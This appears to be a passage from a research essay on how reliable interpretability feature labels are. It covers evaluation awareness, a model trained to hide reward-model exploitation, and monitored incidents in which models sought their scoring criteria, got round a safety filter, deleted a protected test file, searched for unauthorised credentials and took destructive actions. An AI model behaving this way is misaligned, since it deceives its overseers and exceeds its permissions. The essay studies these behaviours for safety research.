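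The features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The researchers take this as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. But a response that places an order contains a quantity and trading code, while a refusal doesn't, so the features may be responding only to the format of the order. Even if the labels are only roughly right, they are useful here because they suggest this mundane explanation, which the plots alone would not reveal. A fairer test would compare illegal trades with legal ones.

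Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams of people investigated it. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe this exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released a copy of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. Because researchers know the objective, they can check whether a label leads an auditor to it, which they can't do with an ordinary commercial model.

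*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* used a public SAE on an open model of this kind to compare responses in which the model hid its behaviour with responses in which it confessed. It found 43 features that differed, even after a strict correction for the number of features tested. The result held in separate releases of the data when the analysis covered only the model's own responses, but disappeared when the analysis averaged over the whole conversation.

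A confession and a denial also use different words, so features could separate them without having anything to do with concealment. The analysis therefore included the base model, which had no deceptive training. Some of the 43 features reflected language patterns that the base model already had and the training strengthened, while others seemed to come from the training itself. All 43 passed the statistical test, but labelling them all "concealment" would have been wrong for an unknown number of them.

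### How Anthropic inferred that Claude had noticed its tests

AI developers now use labelled features in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. One concern is evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, it may not behave as well in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an unusually detailed case. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer, then took the final model and an earlier version from the same training process and ran both on the same test scenarios. It ranked features by how much their average activation had grown between the two versions. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people wrote their own for features of interest, using the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted.

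The feature that grew most on one set of tempting scenarios was labeled "Fake or suspicious content". Three others that grew on such tests were labeled "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The published rankings mark all four as human labels that replaced automated ones, so this part of the safety case depends on how people read the examples.

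None of the four labels mentions tests. Anthropic reasonably inferred evaluation awareness from the combination, but other explanations are possible. The scenarios often involve wrongdoing, such as deleting audit records, and the first feature promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake". The wrongdoing alone can't explain why activation grew, because both versions of the model processed the same text. But training could have made the model more sensitive to fraud rather than to tests. Researchers could check by comparing the feature's activation on realistic accounts of fraud with its activation on obviously artificial scenarios without wrongdoing.

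Anthropic also suppressed these features while the model worked through 100 of the scenarios, along with six more features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and four directions made by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When nothing was suppressed, the model said more than 80% of the time that it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved.

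Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features with equal force reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also notes that even the steered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%.

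The random features are a valuable control because they make it unlikely that just any push of that size would have caused the misbehaviour, at least for the strongest effects (a rate of 1% is a single scenario). But they can't show that the push removed evaluation awareness rather than, say, wariness about fraud. That would require a comparison with features that have related labels.

Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely because the prompts and the features' examples contain no obvious reference to good or bad conduct. For the features, the researchers therefore used their reading of the examples to interpret an experiment that might otherwise have tested that reading. The four directions made from prompts provide more independent support because nobody had to name them from top examples, so the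 strongest evidence for Anthropic's interpretation is that the two methods agree.

The effects also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic also tested the four original features on 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version of the model, and they predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Even if "evaluation awareness" is the right interpretation, these features account for little of the variation in misbehaviour between responses.

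Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and the same system card mentions in support that no deception or secrecy features appeared among those that changed during training. It warns that this doesn't rule deception out. To appear among them, a deception feature would have to exist in the SAE, have a recognisable label, and become more active between the two versions. A model that was already deceptive in the earlier version might show no change.

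### Finding an incident and explaining it

A wrong label does less harm when researchers use it only to decide what to read. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes this kind of monitoring during training. An automated system found features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by comparing prompts that contained the concept with similar prompts that didn't. It then flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of an ordinary sample.

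By design, about 1% of ordinary transcripts would pass that threshold for any one feature. If 50 features fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would pass for at least one. Anthropic therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying ones.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its task's scoring criteria. A feature labeled "strategic manipulation" had fired. The finding holds even if that label is wrong, because anyone can read the search commands in the transcript.

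Another case depends much more on the label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labeled as guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired while it made this plan. Anthropic says the model ignored an implied restriction while internally representing this as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding such behavior could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The transcript shows only that the model emptied the files. The claim that it represented this as wrong depends on the feature's label, and the feature might also respond to apologies, mistakes or awkward workarounds.

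A third incident shows how a second method can change the interpretation. A safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features labeled evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote this plan. A reader who saw only those labels would probably conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong.

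Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in sentences. Its descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check but don't show that the model thought this was wrong. Verbalisers can invent details, so the descriptions aren't proof either, but Anthropic's conclusion is more careful than the one the feature labels suggest.

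The two methods also gave different results when the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned grading, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader fired. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature. That explanation is plausible, but it applies equally when no deception feature fires, so a researcher who accepts it shouldn't treat that result as good evidence of honesty.

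Anthropic checked the verbaliser's reports of evaluation awareness on ordinary work. Its descriptions suggested that the model was treating the task as a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns of internal coding sessions, or 0.3%. In the safety audits, about 7.6% of turns showed some sign of evaluation awareness. Few published uses of labelled features include a comparison like this. Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations where more is at stake.

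Later assessments rely on similar evidence for claims about what a model knows. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Outside readers can judge whether an action was destructive, but to judge the claim about awareness they need to know how the researchers interpreted the model's activations. Anthropic made a more limited claim about Claude Sonnet 5 the same month, finding that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

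By November, the company was publishing a score for how often such awareness mattered. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence of awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. 43% of transcripts scored at that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

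The 43% combines at least three judgements: what the activations mean, whether they amount to awareness of a test, and whether that awareness shaped a choice. If each judgement were independent and right 90% of the time, all three would be right for 73% of transcripts. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge can find a connection between a thought and a choice even if the model would have made the same choice without the thought, so a high score can't replace an experiment.

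### When steering can rescue a doubtful label

Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, which reading examples cannot. If suppressing a feature makes a model misbehave, that result holds whatever the feature is called. Someone who only wants to know whether the feature restrains misbehaviour in a particular set of tests doesn't need a label, but the label matters when they want to predict behaviour in other situations.

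Researchers can also misread a steering experiment that barely changes behaviour. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering Claude Opus 4.5 against evaluation awareness made it mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. The model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or steering may have reduced its tendency to mention tests without changing what it believed. Hua would be somewhat more confident that hidden awareness had gone if the mentions fell to zero, and proposes steering several layers at once. A commenter replied that the mentions could fall to zero because steering suppressed something else, such as a willingness to say controversial things, while leaving the awareness intact.

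Changing a feature's strength can also have effects that don't fit a simple label. In one Mythos Preview session, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired during the search. Anthropic found that suppressing the feature and amplifying it both reduced the searching. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was suppressed, but when it was amplified, the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, while stronger amplification made it less common.

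Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so strengthening it slightly prompts the action, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. The content of the refusals supports this, because the model starts calling the task unsafe, as one would expect from the label. The rate of searching alone would have been a weak test, since researchers could have read either an increase or a decrease as fitting the label.

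An average can also hide cases where steering has the opposite effect. On a set of questions about gun rights, steering a model more strongly produced a smooth rise in the average effect, but a substantial share of the individual questions moved the opposite way. Suppose steering raises a score by 1 on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average rises by 0.4, but a label based on that average would give the wrong prediction for 30% of the questions.

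Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the 100 scenarios can't show such a split. The unsteered model never misbehaved, so suppressing a feature could only leave its behaviour in each scenario unchanged or make it worse. The earlier version of the model misbehaved occasionally, so suppression could also have improved its behaviour. Publishing that version's results for each scenario would show whether suppression ever prevented misbehaviour.

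Successful steering also doesn't show when a feature fires on its own. Researchers usually steer at every token, with a strength chosen to produce a visible effect without making the text incoherent, while the feature may normally fire on only a few tokens and more weakly. Because what activates a feature often differs from what it promotes, a feature could make a model confess when amplified and still be useless for detecting lies. The feature for articles and linking words in the Secret Agenda experiment may be an example.

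Steering is therefore most useful for checking a doubtful label when two candidate labels predict different results. For "Fake or suspicious content", the candidates might be awareness of a test and wariness about fraud. Researchers could suppress the feature in an obviously artificial scenario that tempts Claude to cause harm but involves no fraud, and in a realistic fraud case with no sign of a test. If misbehaviour rose only in the first, that would support awareness of a test. If it rose only in the second, Claude was probably reacting to the fraud, and the feature would be poor evidence that it had noticed it was in a test.
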